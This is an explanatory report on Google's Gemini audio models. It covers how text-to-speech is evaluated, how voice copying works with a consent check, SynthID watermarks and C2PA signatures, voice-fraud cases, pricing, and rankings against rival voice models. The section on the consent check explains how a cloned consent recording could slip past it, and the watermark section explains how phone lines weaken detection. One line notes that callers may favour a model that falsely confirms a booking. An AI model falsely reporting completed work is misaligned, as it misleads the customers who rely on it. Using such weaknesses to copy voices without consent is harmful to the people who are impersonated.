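In both of Artificial Analysis' arenas, a voter hears two readings of the same text and must choose one. According to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the model names stay hidden until after the vote, the order is random, and the clips are equally loud. Most votes come from paid listeners, who for English are native speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom.

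Voters can't call a tie, so the scores don't show how often two models sound equally good. VoiceArena's *TTS Benchmark · June 2026* (2026), which may or may not come from the arena that Google cites, allowed ties. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS won 6,851 comparisons, lost 1,031 and tied 4,855. It won 87% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, but only 54% of all its comparisons.

Overall scores rarely reveal why listeners prefer one voice to another, so Askable Labs' *VOICE-H*, a test that compares AI voices with human recordings, asks people for the reason behind each preference. One listener may prefer a warm voice, while another objects to a strange pause.

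The more natural-sounding reading can also be wrong. In the shop's script, "lead" should rhyme with "need", but the model could pronounce it like the metal. It could also read "B4150" as "B four thousand one hundred and fifty", which is harder to match to a printed label. A voter who isn't checking the text might still choose that clip for its pleasant voice.

Artificial Analysis therefore tests pronunciation separately. Each model reads the same difficult sentences, and usually at least three people judge whether it said each marked word or number correctly. The sentences include words with two pronunciations, shorthand such as "1 tsp", exact codes and email addresses, and unusual names. The score is the share of yes answers among all yes and no answers.

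Arena votes are just as weak a test of whether a model follows stage directions. If Tom's line comes out calm instead of worried, a listener who doesn't know about the direction may prefer it. Hume's style-tag test measures this more directly, but its score for single tags is little guide to how a model handles a script that combines a mood, a speed, a gasp and an interruption. A vote on one clip also can't show that an audiobook's narrator sounds different by chapter nine.

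The shop should have someone listen to the finished recording with the script in hand. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe could help find skipped words, but it might miss the mispronounced "lead" because it uses context to interpret speech and could transcribe the intended word anyway.

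## How Google limits voice copying and marks generated speech

With voice replication, either of the 3.8 text-to-speech models can read the shop's kettle guide in the voice of a real person, such as the shop assistant whom regular customers know from the phone. Google recommends Flash-Lite, the cheaper model, for this job.

### Copying a voice, step by step

The assistant first records a sample. Thirty seconds is enough, according to Keverenge, which is about 75 words at a normal pace.

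Next, the assistant records a spoken statement of consent. Microsoft has a similar rule for its custom voices. Speakers give their name and acknowledge that a company they name will create and use a synthetic version of their voice.

Google then verifies the consent, which includes checking that the same person speaks in both recordings. Software can do this by computing a similarity score, like those researchers use for translated voices, and accepting the pair if the score is above a threshold. A high threshold may reject a speaker who caught a cold between recordings, while a low one may accept the speaker's sibling. Google's developer guide doesn't give the method or an error rate.

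If the recordings pass, Google stores the voice by default and gives the shop an ID, as with any other custom voice. The shop can instead ask for a voice key, which it keeps itself and expires after seven days. A key would suit a single recording session, and it makes the shop less likely to still be using the assistant's voice long after the assistant has left.

### What the consent check stops

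The check mainly stops people who have a recording of someone but no permission to copy their voice. Thirty seconds of speech is easy to find in a podcast, a social media video or a long voicemail greeting. But the check also requires a spoken consent statement, and if an impostor reads it, their voice shouldn't match the sample.

The consent check is weaker against someone who can already imitate the voice. An impostor could use other cloning software to fake the consent statement, and a similarity check might accept it because a good clone sounds like the real voice. To catch this, Google would also have to detect synthetic speech or ask for something the impostor could not prepare in advance.

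Speechify, one of Google's rivals, has moved in that direction by issuing a new challenge for each consent recording. Each challenge expires quickly and allows only one attempt, even if that attempt is refused. An old recording therefore won't work, though a fast enough cloning tool might still produce the answer in time. Speechify is retiring its previous method, which only required the developer to enter the speaker's name and email address.

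The assistant's consent to create a voice doesn't cover every later use of it, but the shop can then type any script, including an advertisement the assistant would have refused to read. The two need their own agreement about permitted uses and about who deletes the voice, and when.

Many frauds don't need a particular person's voice. A caller who claims to be from the victim's bank can use any of the 2,000 preset voices, since the victim has probably never spoken to the real employee.

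### Custom voices in Gemini 4 Live

Google also requires verbal consent verification for custom voices in the December live models. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reports that only Tier 3 projects in the Gemini API, a tier for developers who have spent more, can use voice replication. Google's text-to-speech guide lists no such restriction.

Being stricter with a live model makes sense. A trick that relies on a cloned recording may fail if a worried parent asks an unexpected question, but Gemini 4 Live could answer in the copied voice within half a second. A spending requirement makes throwaway accounts more expensive and leaves a payment record for investigators, though it doesn't show that a developer is honest.

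### Where replication is unavailable

According to Keverenge, Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio, its web workspace for developers, in the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois. Keverenge described these as examples, so there may be others. Some coverage adds Switzerland, which is outside the European Economic Area.

The shop prices its kettles in pounds, so it is probably in the UK and can't copy the assistant's voice in AI Studio. It could still design a similar voice from a description.

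The block may not cover the Gemini API, which would leave replication open to developers in London. Google's guide offers replication through both the API and AI Studio and lists no excluded regions for either, but it may simply omit the restriction. It is unclear whose location counts when, for example, an actor in Chicago records a sample for a company in New York. Keverenge gives no legal reason for the choice of regions. It would be safer for a business to check these points in Google's terms before it records anyone.

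### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is meant to help after the speech has left Google's systems. In a simple version, software uses a secret key to generate a sequence w of +1s and −1s that looks random. It multiplies the sequence by a small strength α and adds it to the samples of the recording, x:

y = x + αw

The listener hears, at most, a trace of hiss. A detector with the same key regenerates w, multiplies it by the samples it receives and takes the average:

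score = (1/n) Σ yᵢwᵢ = α + (1/n) Σ xᵢwᵢ

The speech is unrelated to the secret pattern, so the last term tends towards zero as the recording gets longer. Its typical size is σ/√n, where σ measures the loudness of the speech and n is the number of samples. A score near α suggests a watermark, and a score near zero suggests none.

Suppose α is 1% of σ. In one second of audio at 24,000 samples a second, the watermark adds only about 1.5 times the random variation to the detector's score, which is too little for reliable detection. In 10 seconds, it adds 4.9 times the random variation. With a detection threshold of four times the random variation, the detector wrongly flags about one in 30,000 unmarked clips and finds the watermark in about 82% of marked 10-second clips.

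Detecting the watermark is much harder over a phone call. Traditional phone networks carry 8,000 samples a second, and Google's text-to-speech models can produce audio at that rate. Audio at this rate contains no frequencies above 4,000 hertz, compared with a limit of 12,000 hertz at Google's usual rate. If the watermark is spread evenly across the range, two thirds of it disappears. In this simplified model, the signal in a 10-second clip falls to 2.8 times the random variation, and the detector finds it only about 12% of the time. Engineers can compensate by concentrating the watermark in the frequencies that phones carry.

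Google marks generated speech with a watermark called SynthID. When Google introduced the audio version in 2023, it said that SynthID added a signal to a spectrogram, then converted the result back into a sound wave, and was designed to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Meshram and Gubin wrote in April that all audio from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS carried SynthID and that detection was reliable, but they gave no detection rate for phone calls or re-recorded speech.

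Independent tests of other watermarks give reason for caution. *How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine published methods against 109 configurations of 22 types of distortion, including ordinary signal processing, playback and re-recording, and processing by AI models. None withstood every distortion. The study didn't test SynthID's audio watermark, so it can't show whether Google's is stronger, but it does show that developers who claim robustness should list the conditions they tested.

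### What a SynthID check requires

To check a suspicious message, someone needs a recording of it and access to Google's detector. A person who answers a fraudulent call usually has neither during the call, so the check is more useful afterwards, to a journalist with a leaked clip or a bank investigating a complaint. In 2025 Google announced a web portal, SynthID Detector, and opened it first to a limited group of testers.

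A positive result indicates that Google's software generated at least part of the audio. It doesn't identify the person who typed the script or show that they meant to deceive anyone, since the shop's harmless kettle guide would also test positive.

If SynthID detects no watermark, the recording could be of a real person, come from another company's model, or be Google speech whose watermark has become too faint to detect. People therefore can't rely on SynthID alone to tell whether a voice is real.

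### Signed records attached to the file

Google also adds C2PA credentials to replicated speech, Keverenge reported. A credential is a digitally signed record of where a file came from, such as the software that made it. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that wrote the standard for these credentials.

The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the audio, then signs the hash and the record with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash to see whether the audio has changed. Altering even one sample normally produces a different hash.

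This makes a valid credential strong evidence of origin, and checking it doesn't require Google's detector. But the record is attached to the file and isn't part of the sound, so it is lost if someone plays the file over a phone line. Many programs also drop it when they convert the audio to another format.

Ordinary production work can also remove the signature. Suppose the shop wants the assistant's copied voice to talk to Tom in the kettle guide. As with a designed voice, the shop has to generate each turn separately. Google advises developers to request raw audio, or to cut the 44-byte header off each file, before joining the pieces. Signatures on the original pieces don't cover the new file, so the shop would have to sign the finished guide itself. The SynthID watermark should still be present in each piece, because joining them doesn't alter the sound.

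By default, the models stream speech as raw samples without a file header, which leaves no obvious place in the audio for a credential. People who call a voice agent would not see a credential even if the audio carried one.

### Voice fraud and human listeners

Most people who receive a cloned voice message can judge it only by listening. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played people real voices and copies made with ElevenLabs' software. Listeners thought a copy and the original were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

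Lavan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*. Their participants judged 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated. They called the real voices human 62% of the time and the clones 58%. If a voice is equally likely to be real or cloned, a listener's judgement that it is human raises the chance that it is real from 50% to 52% (62 / (62 + 58)). Generic AI voices, which didn't copy anyone, passed as human only 41% of the time.

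Neither study tested Gemini 3.8, and both used short clips from strangers. People may do better with the voice of a close relative, whose habits of speech they know, or worse when the message is frightening and the phone line is bad.

Criminals and political operatives have used imitated voices. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake versions of colleagues. In May 2025, the FBI warned of AI-generated voice messages that imitated senior US officials.

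All three came before Gemini's text-to-speech models offered replication, so they show the danger of voice copying in general, not a failure by Google. A consent check would have made it harder to copy Biden's voice with Gemini, but whoever made the calls could have chosen a tool without one. At Arup, a watermark would have helped only if someone had tested the audio before the employee sent the money, so the employee needed a way to confirm the request outside the call.

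In a responsibility report, Google (2026) describes general measures against misuse beyond consent and watermarks, including training models to follow its content policies and adding filters outside the models. Such filters can catch an explicit threat, but they are less reliable with a line like "Mum, I've lost my phone, can you send me £500?", because the same line could appear in a radio play or a bank's fraud-awareness video.

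### Safety testing in the model cards

Google DeepMind's August model card for the translation and transcription models lists the types of safety testing but omits the results, including the number of harmful requests tested and the share that the models refused. Google ran automated and human evaluations during and after training, had specialist teams test the models against its policies, and held an ethics and safety review before release. The card doesn't mention impersonation, although the translation model imitates the speaker's voice.

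Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for safety policies, risks and mitigations. That card is a poor substitute here because Gemini 3 Pro produces only text, and testing written answers can't show whether a speech model might copy the wrong person's voice.

The most specific safety finding concerns the extreme risks covered by Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets warning levels for dangerous abilities such as giving serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most capable models when it published the card, and neither reached any of the levels. Because it judged that the audio models added no meaningful new abilities of this kind, it concluded that they were unlikely to reach the levels either. That is a reasonable inference about weapons, but a model doesn't need exceptional reasoning ability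 to help someone imitate the voice of a customer's daughter.

Two years earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) was more specific about voice. It lists unauthorized voice generation as a separate risk, along with identifying people by their voices and guessing sensitive traits from how they sound. Unauthorized voice generation can happen by accident. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began speaking in a voice like the user's.

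The August card doesn't cover the models that offer voice replication. Google DeepMind has a separate card for the 3.8 live and text-to-speech models, last updated on 24 September, the day after the text-to-speech launch. According to TrustList, it also published a card for the Gemini 4 audio models on 2 December. TrustList's summary of that card covers inputs, outputs and availability but includes no safety results. For a business deciding whether to copy an employee's voice, the most useful figures would be how often the consent check accepts the wrong person and how often the SynthID watermark can still be detected after a phone call.

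## Where the models can be used and what they cost

Someone who only wants to talk to Gemini or translate a conversation can use Google's apps, where Google chooses the model. A business like the shop has to connect its own software to a model and pay for the audio the model processes.

### Google's own products

Gemini 4 Live and 4 Live Translate began reaching Google's products on 2 December. Some products still use older models.

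| Product | Model | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 4 Live for conversation, 3.5 Transcribe for dictation | None reported |
| Search Live | 4 Live, 3.5 Transcribe | None reported |
| Google Translate | 4 Live Translate | Android and iOS apps |
| Google Meet | 4 Live Translate | Subscribers to Google's AI plans first |
| Gmail and Keep | 3.5 Transcribe, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | None reported |
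| Docs | 3.5 Transcribe | None reported |
| Gboard, Google's phone keyboard | 3.5 Transcribe | Rambler, a dictation feature, only in some countries and languages |
| Gemini Notebook and Vids | Probably a text-to-speech model | Version unclear |
| Antigravity, Google's coding tool | 4 Live, 3.5 Transcribe | None reported |
| Samsung's intelligent eyewear, due on 10 December | 4 Live, 4 Live Translate | US and South Korean accounts |

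Google put 3.8 Live Extended Thinking into Gmail and Keep in September. Neither app is among the products McNeal reported for 4 Live, so both may still use the older model. Gemini Notebook, a research tool, and Vids, a video editor, both offer generated narration, which is a task for the text-to-speech models.

In August, Android Authority reported that 3.5 Transcribe would later come to Chrome, so people could dictate into any text box on a web page. In the Gemini app for Mac, the model can also pass a spoken request, such as one for an image, to another Gemini model.

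Google's December announcement doesn't make clear whether the new translation model has reached Meet users with Workspace, Google's office software for organisations. McNeal understood that business and Workspace subscribers would have to wait a little longer. Some may already have the older model, 3.5 Live Translate. Google began a private preview of it for selected Workspace customers in June and promised a wider release later in the year, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google releases Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. A company that wants translated meetings can check its own account before planning around the feature.

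The glasses have the strictest country limit. Kowalski (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* that they work only with US and South Korean accounts. A British visitor who bought a pair in Seoul might therefore be unable to use them with a British account.

### Three routes for developers

The quickest way to try a model is in AI Studio. The shop's owner could pretend to be a customer with a leaking kettle and hear how 4 Live handles the return before anyone writes software. AI Studio also has a switch for proactive video.

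The shop would use the Gemini API to put a model into its own product. It would send recordings for transcription and scripts for text-to-speech as ordinary requests, but would need the Live API's continuous connection for conversation and translation.

The Live API doesn't answer phone calls itself, so the shop also needs a service that connects calls to it. PPC Land reported in June that the developer platforms Agora, Fishjam, LiveKit, Pipecat and Vision Agents had all connected to the Live API, which is part of this work. The shop pays phone charges and any platform fees on top of Google's prices.

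Larger companies can use Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which offers dedicated support, extra security and compliance features, reserved capacity and discounts for heavy use. On 2 December, 4 Live was still "coming soon" there, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* doesn't list it among the Gemini 4 models. A company whose rules require this platform can use 3.8 Live in the meantime.

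### What preview status means

Gemini 4 Live is a preview, and according to AI Founders' *Gemini 4 Live stojí třetinu ceny OpenAI* (2026), Google does not yet offer business contract terms for it.

Google DeepMind lists 3.8 Live, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and 3.5 Live Translate as generally available, meaning Google considers them ready for regular use. The transcription model is probably past the preview stage too, because Google's names for preview models usually end in "preview" and the name developers use for this one is `gemini-3.5-transcribe`.

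Google warned in August that preview models may change before they become stable and that they have stricter rate limits. A change could break something that worked when the shop tested it. For example, the model might start confirming refunds in different words or call `create_return` earlier in the conversation. The shop would need to repeat its test calls regularly after launch.

Rate limits matter most at busy times. If the shop gets 10,000 six-minute calls a month, spread over 30 ten-hour days, it averages 3.3 calls at once. It could have 20 at once on the Monday after it ships a faulty batch of kettles.

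The shop could build on 4 Live and keep 3.8 Live as a fallback. It should then choose a voice that both models offer, or customers may hear a different one when the software switches. It is hard to predict how long the preview will last. 3.5 Live Translate was still a preview in August, two months after its release. 3.8 Live was generally available within five weeks of its release, by the time Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026) appeared on 21 October.

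### Prices by token and by minute

Google charges by the token, with separate prices for what goes into the model and what comes out. At 25 tokens a second, a minute of sound is 1,500 tokens, so

price per minute = 1,500 × price per million tokens / 1,000,000.

The table gives Google's August prices for three models and a price for 3.5 Transcribe from LLM Reference.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Input, per minute | Output, per minute |
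|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | $3.00 | $12.00 | $0.0045 | $0.018 |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | $3.50 | $21.00 | $0.0053 | $0.0315 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | $2.00 | $12.00 (text) | $0.003 | about $0.0024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $1.00 (text) | $20.00 | under $0.001 | $0.03 |

The estimates for text assume 150 spoken words a minute, or about 200 tokens.

These prices are older than 4 Live, but they probably still apply to it. AI Founders puts 4 Live at about $0.023 a minute. With 3.1 Flash Live, a minute of input costs $0.0045 and a minute of output costs $0.018, for a total of $0.0225, which rounds to the same figure. TestingCatalog also reported that 4 Live costs the same as 3.8 Live.

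The price of 4 Live Translate is less certain. TestingCatalog's summary could mean that it also costs the same as 3.8 Live, which would make it more than a third cheaper than the June translator. Until a business can confirm the new price, the June model's price of $0.0368 a minute is the safer one to budget for.

### The bill for 10,000 calls

At $0.023 a minute, 10,000 calls of six minutes cost

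10,000 × 6 × $0.023 = $1,380.

This is probably too high for the sound alone, because it pays for a minute of input and a minute of output in every minute of the call, as if the customer and the model both talked the whole time. In practice they take turns, and output costs four times as much as input. A closer estimate is

cost per call = $0.0045 × minutes of sound sent + $0.018 × minutes the model speaks.

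Suppose the customer and the model each speak for two and a half minutes and the line is silent for one minute. If the shop's software sends audio for all six minutes, the call costs 6 × $0.0045 + 2.5 × $0.018 = $0.072, and the 10,000 calls cost $720.

The minute of silence accounts for only $45 of that, assuming Google counts silence like any other sound. Filtering it out could cause trouble, since Google's servers normally use silence to detect the end of a turn. The shop would save more, $90, if the model spoke for half a minute less in each call.

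Conversation history could add much more. To answer a new question, a model needs the earlier part of the call, and some voice services charge for that history again at every turn. If Google does this for 4 Live, and the call has 12 exchanges that each add 30 seconds of sound (750 tokens), the input comes to

750 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 58,500 tokens,

compared with 9,000 if each second counts once. The cost of a call would rise from $0.072 to about $0.22, and the total from $720 to about $2,200. Context window compression would limit the increase in long calls. The simplest way for the shop to find out is to make a few test calls and look at the token counts on its bill.

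Google also charges for thinking tokens as output, though the caller never hears them. If the model uses 500 thinking tokens for each of 10 replies, a call uses 5,000. The 10,000 calls would then cost $225 more at 3.1 Flash Live's text price of $4.50 per million tokens, or $600 more at its audio price.

AI Founders points out that 4 Live's price, speed and benchmark score come from different settings. The model got its score with thinking set to high, so a business may not get that performance for $0.023 a minute.

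The cost of video is hard to estimate. In August, Google's price for 3.1 Flash Live was $1.00 per million tokens of images or video, which it said equaled $0.002 a minute. That adds $120 to the cost of 10,000 six-minute calls. But at the Live API's documented rate of 258 tokens per second of video, the price comes to about $0.015 a minute, or $929 for the same calls. The lower figure may be based on smaller or fewer images. Developers of an app that uses a camera for hours should test it with real video before setting a price for customers.

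A smaller charge applies if the shop sets up its agent to use Google Search. The first 5,000 searches a month are free, and each further 1,000 cost $14. One request can lead to several searches, and Google charges for each. If each of the 10,000 calls used two searches, the shop would pay $210. Looking up an order in the shop's own database doesn't count as a Google search.

On the business platform, Gemini 4's text models cost 10% more through a non-global endpoint, such as a regional one. If Google adds the same surcharge to 4 Live, the $1,380 becomes $1,518.

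### When a cheap call is expensive

AI Founders recommends that businesses calculate the cost per resolved call before switching suppliers. A failed call costs the business much more than a few cents if the customer then has to speak to a person.

Suppose each failed call takes $5 of an employee's time (an invented figure). If 4 Live fails about 20% of the time, as it did on τ-Voice 2.0, failures add an average of $1 to every call. That is about seven times the cost of the model, which is $0.138 for a six-minute call at $0.023 a minute. Reducing the failure rate by three percentage points would save more than the model costs.

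The extra thinking in the earlier example costs $0.0225 a call, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one failure in every 222 calls. That seems likely for complicated returns but less likely for simple bookings.

### Translation, transcripts and narration

For the German-speaking customer, the shop needs two translation sessions. If both receive sound for all six minutes and each produces three minutes of speech, the call costs 12 × $0.00525 + 6 × $0.0315 = $0.25 with the June translator. That is more than three times the $0.072 for a call that 4 Live handles alone, and the shop also has to pay the assistant on the line.

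Transcripts are much cheaper. Transcribing all 60,000 minutes of calls with 3.5 Transcribe would cost about $180 for the audio and $144 for the text. Speaker labels and timestamps would raise the total slightly because they add to the output.

At 3.1 Flash TTS's prices, a shop's two-minute kettle guide costs about six cents and a ten-hour audiobook about $18. Google halved the price for batch requests, which suit work that isn't urgent. The 3.8 models came out later, so their prices may differ. The price hardly matters for short recordings like the guide, and the shop would spend far more to have someone check the pronunciation.

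### What Google does with the audio

According to Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*, developers on the free plan can use certain models without paying for tokens, but Google uses their content to improve its products. It doesn't do this with content from the paid plan. For a voice agent, the content includes customers' voices, names, addresses and order numbers.

The shop should therefore use the free plan only for rehearsals in which staff play the customers and invent the details. In 2025, Google's API terms also allowed human reviewers to read content from the free service. The terms required developers to use the paid service for any app offered to people in the UK, the European Economic Area or Switzerland. If those rules still apply, a British shop can't run its customer line on the free plan.

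Paying does not stop Google from storing custom voices, or calls when session resumption is on.

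## How Gemini Audio compares with rival voice models

Among the leading models for live conversation, Gemini 4 Live is the quickest to start speaking and one of the best at completing difficult customer-service calls. But people who talk to it tend to prefer several rivals, and even Google's older 3.8 Live. In early December 2026, Gemini 4 Live ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' overall index of voice models, with 84.7 points. Phonic 1.1 led with 90.1, followed by Phonic 1 and SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0.

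### The rivals and their designs

Like Gemini, most of the top rivals are native audio models. They include the Phonic and Grok models, Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus, StepFun's StepAudio 3 Realtime and ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime v1 Max.

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 splits the job between two models. OpenAI announced the developer version on 10 September in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. According to the announcement, the voice model can listen and speak at the same time, and it can hand harder reasoning and actions to another model. If a customer wants to return the leaking kettle without its box, the voice model could ask what is wrong with the kettle while the second model checks the shop's packaging rule. Unlike in a cascade, the voice model handles both incoming and outgoing sound.

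OpenAI's current model may do better than the scores below, because Artificial Analysis' table still lists GPT-Live-1 and not the newer GPT-Live-1.1. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reported that GPT-Live-1.1 opened to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, after five weeks in ChatGPT's paid Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI says the new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably, which would help with order numbers, and developers can choose which model does the reasoning.

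ElevenLabs sells both a native model and a cascade, ElevenLabs Agents. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* shows that, as of July, the cascade combined ElevenLabs' own transcriber and speech generator with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text model, though Artificial Analysis' August announcement lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini instead. Cascades from Inworld and Cartesia also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google was supplying part of its competitors' voice agents.

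### Scores, speeds and costs

The table uses Artificial Analysis' results from early December. τ-Voice 2.0 tests models on simulated customer-service calls, and the Elo ratings come from the Speech Agent Arena, where people compare models in live calls. The ranks in brackets are among the 25 native models with a rating. A dash means Artificial Analysis gives no setting or result.

| Model | Thinking level | τ-Voice 2.0 | Time to first audio | Arena Elo (rank) | Arena task success | Test cost per minute |
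|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | High | about 87% | 0.80 s | 1051 (5th) | 93.0% | $0.070 |
| Phonic 1 | High | about 85% | 0.61 s | 1014 (6th) | 93.8% | $0.070 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | Medium | about 81% | 1.34 s | 984 (joint 10th) | 88.3% | $0.097 |
| Gemini 4 Live | High | 79.6% | 0.39 s | 949 (16th) | 90.8% | $0.069 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | Low | about 75% | 1.24 s | 1001 (7th) | 90.2% | $0.075 |
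| Grok Voice 3.0 | – | about 67% | 0.81 s | 1062 (4th) | 94.8% | $0.080 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | High | 65.1% | 1.35 s | 927 (20th) | 86.0% | $0.058 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | – | about 60% | 1.54 s | 844 (24th) | 87.4% | $0.074 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | – | about 58% | 0.57 s | 993 (9th) | 88.5% | $0.080 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | – | about 36% | 1.18 s | 1063 (joint 2nd) | 94.6% | $0.014 |
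| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High | about 36% | 1.21 s | 954 (15th) | 91.2% | $0.179 |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | – | – | 1.14 s | 974 (12th) | 62.7% | $0.082 |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | – | – | 8.83 s | – | – | – |

The approximate τ-Voice scores are again estimates from Artificial Analysis' index, which averages τ-Voice 2.0, Big Bench Audio (spoken reasoning questions), arena task success and an arena score calculated from the Elo rating:

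τ-Voice 2.0 = 4 × index − Big Bench Audio − task success − arena score.

For GPT-Live-1 with Astra, that gives 4 × 83.3 − 90.1 − 88.3 − 74.3 = 80.5. Estimates like this could be off by a few points because Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating it uses in the index, while the published rating keeps changing.

On these figures, Gemini 4 Live and GPT-Live-1 with Astra are about equally good at τ-Voice 2.0. The test has only 150 tasks, so chance alone could easily separate two equal models by four or five points. OpenAI's model also ran under different conditions, with extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to Astra and a simulated caller that generated speech in real time. Phonic 1.1's lead of about seven points over Gemini is harder to attribute to chance but isn't conclusive. Gemini's lead over Grok Voice 3.0, about 13 points, is probably real.

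No single score is enough to choose a voice model. StepAudio 3 Realtime answered 99.7% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 98.3%, but it took almost nine seconds to start answering, which is probably too long for a customer on the phone.

Artificial Analysis also tests turn-taking, with a part of a benchmark called Full Duplex Bench. It puts each model in four situations:

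- The user pauses mid-thought, and the model should stay silent.
- The user finishes, and the model should reply.
- The user interrupts with a new question, and the model should answer it.
- The user murmurs "mm-hmm", and the model should carry on talking.

Gemini 4 Live scored 94.5%, below 3.8 Live (96.1%), Grok Voice 3.0 (97.0%) and StepAudio 3 Realtime (98.9%). The older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored only 72.3% at minimal thinking, yet it has the highest arena rating, 1078. Either people forgive clumsy turn-taking in short calls or the benchmark doesn't measure much of what they notice.

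### How the Speech Agent Arena works

The arena's participants are paid and screened. Each receives one scenario and makes two calls, each to a different hidden model. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, the caller plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient booking a dental check-up. She has to give her member number and ask for Tuesday at 9:30am. If that time is taken, she should book the earliest available morning and have the booking read back to her.

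The model plays Alex, a receptionist at Brightwater Dental. Under its instructions, it must keep replies short and never invent a fact that a tool can provide. To succeed, it has to look up Joanne's registration, check the free times and call `book_slot` with the right time.

After both calls, the participant must choose which conversation was better overall and cannot call a tie. Artificial Analysis turns these votes into Elo ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the ratings that best fit the votes. It fixes OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1,000 points as a reference. On this scale, a 114-point gap between Gemini 4 Live and 3.8 Live means callers would choose the older model about 66% of the time.

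Artificial Analysis measures task success separately, and only in the 15 scenarios that use tools. A language model first checks that the participant made a proper attempt at the task and gave the voice model a fair chance to act. Calls that the participant abandoned halfway don't count. The language model then compares the participant's final request with the log of function calls. It allows small spelling differences in a name the participant never spelled out, but treats a wrong time or an extra booking as a failure.

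The main table leaves out cascades, which also compete in the arena, so Gemini 4 Live could rank lower than 16th when they are included.

### What the confidence intervals allow

Each Elo rating has a 95% confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance differences in who voted. In the Artificial Analysis ranking from before the September Gemini models, the margin was plus or minus 27 to 30 points for models with about 650 to 800 calls, and about 40 points for two models with fewer than 200.

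Gemini 4 Live is only days old, so suppose its margin is 40 points and the margins of the more established models are 28. The margin for the difference between two ratings is then roughly

√(40² + 28²) ≈ 49 points.

Gemini 4 Live scores 22 points above Extended Thinking in the arena. That gap is well within the margin of error, so the results don't yet show which one people prefer. Gemini 4 Live scores 35 points below GPT-Live-1 with Astra, and that gap is also too small to show a preference.

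Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their ratings is unlikely to be luck. Gemini 4 Live's interval would run from 909 to 989 and Phonic 1's from 986 to 1042, a slight overlap. But Phonic 1 leads by 65 points, more than the 49-point margin of error for the difference, so its lead would still be unlikely to be luck. For the true ratings to meet in the overlap, Gemini 4 Live's would have to be near the top of its interval and Phonic 1's near the bottom of its own, which is less likely than either one alone.

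The 114-point gap between Gemini 4 Live and 3.8 Live is much more reliable. Artificial Analysis publishes a rating only once its margin of error is 75 points or less. Even if Gemini 4 Live's margin were 75 points, the margin for the difference would be about 80, so the preference for the September model is unlikely to be due to chance.

Gemini 4 Live's rating may still change. Between the November and December versions of Artificial Analysis' table, Extended Thinking fell from 966 to 927 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra fell from 1027 to 984. A similar change could move Gemini 4 Live several places in the ranking, because eight other models are within 25 points of it.

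Task success rates also have margins of error. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, an earlier SpaceXAI model, succeeded in 94.7% of its calls, with an interval from 91.5% to 96.8%. With a similar number of calls, Gemini 4 Live's 90.8% would have an interval of about 87% to 94%. The arena results are therefore weak evidence that Grok Voice 3.0, at 94.8%, books appointments correctly more often than Gemini.

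### Why callers can prefer a model that fails

Artificial Analysis found in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that the most popular models tended to respond quickly, sound natural and make fewer odd noises. A model can do all of this and still fail to book an appointment. Callers can't see the function calls, so they may be satisfied with a model that falsely confirms a booking.

The two measures also cover different calls. People vote on all 35 scenarios. In 20 of them, the model has no tools and only has to answer questions, such as what a swimming pool's Sunday hours are. A model that is pleasant and accurate in those calls can earn a high rating even if it often gets bookings wrong.

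Callers rate Nova 2.0 Sonic above Gemini 4 Live, by 974 to 949, although Nova completes only 62.7% of its tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completes 91.2% but has a lower rating than Nova, at 954. Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live do well on both measures, with ratings above 1060 and almost 95% of tasks completed.

Gemini 4 Live completes most of its arena tasks, so its low rating must have more to do with how the calls feel. Callers rated 15 slower models above it, even though Artificial Analysis found in August that ratings generally rose as time to first audio fell.

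The openers could be part of the reason. Gemini 4 Live's frequent "Let me..." may become tiresome over a dozen replies, and any silence after it may feel awkward. Extended Thinking, which describes its progress aloud while it reasons, has the lowest rating of Google's current models. However, plain 3.8 Live also gives early acknowledgements, and callers like it.
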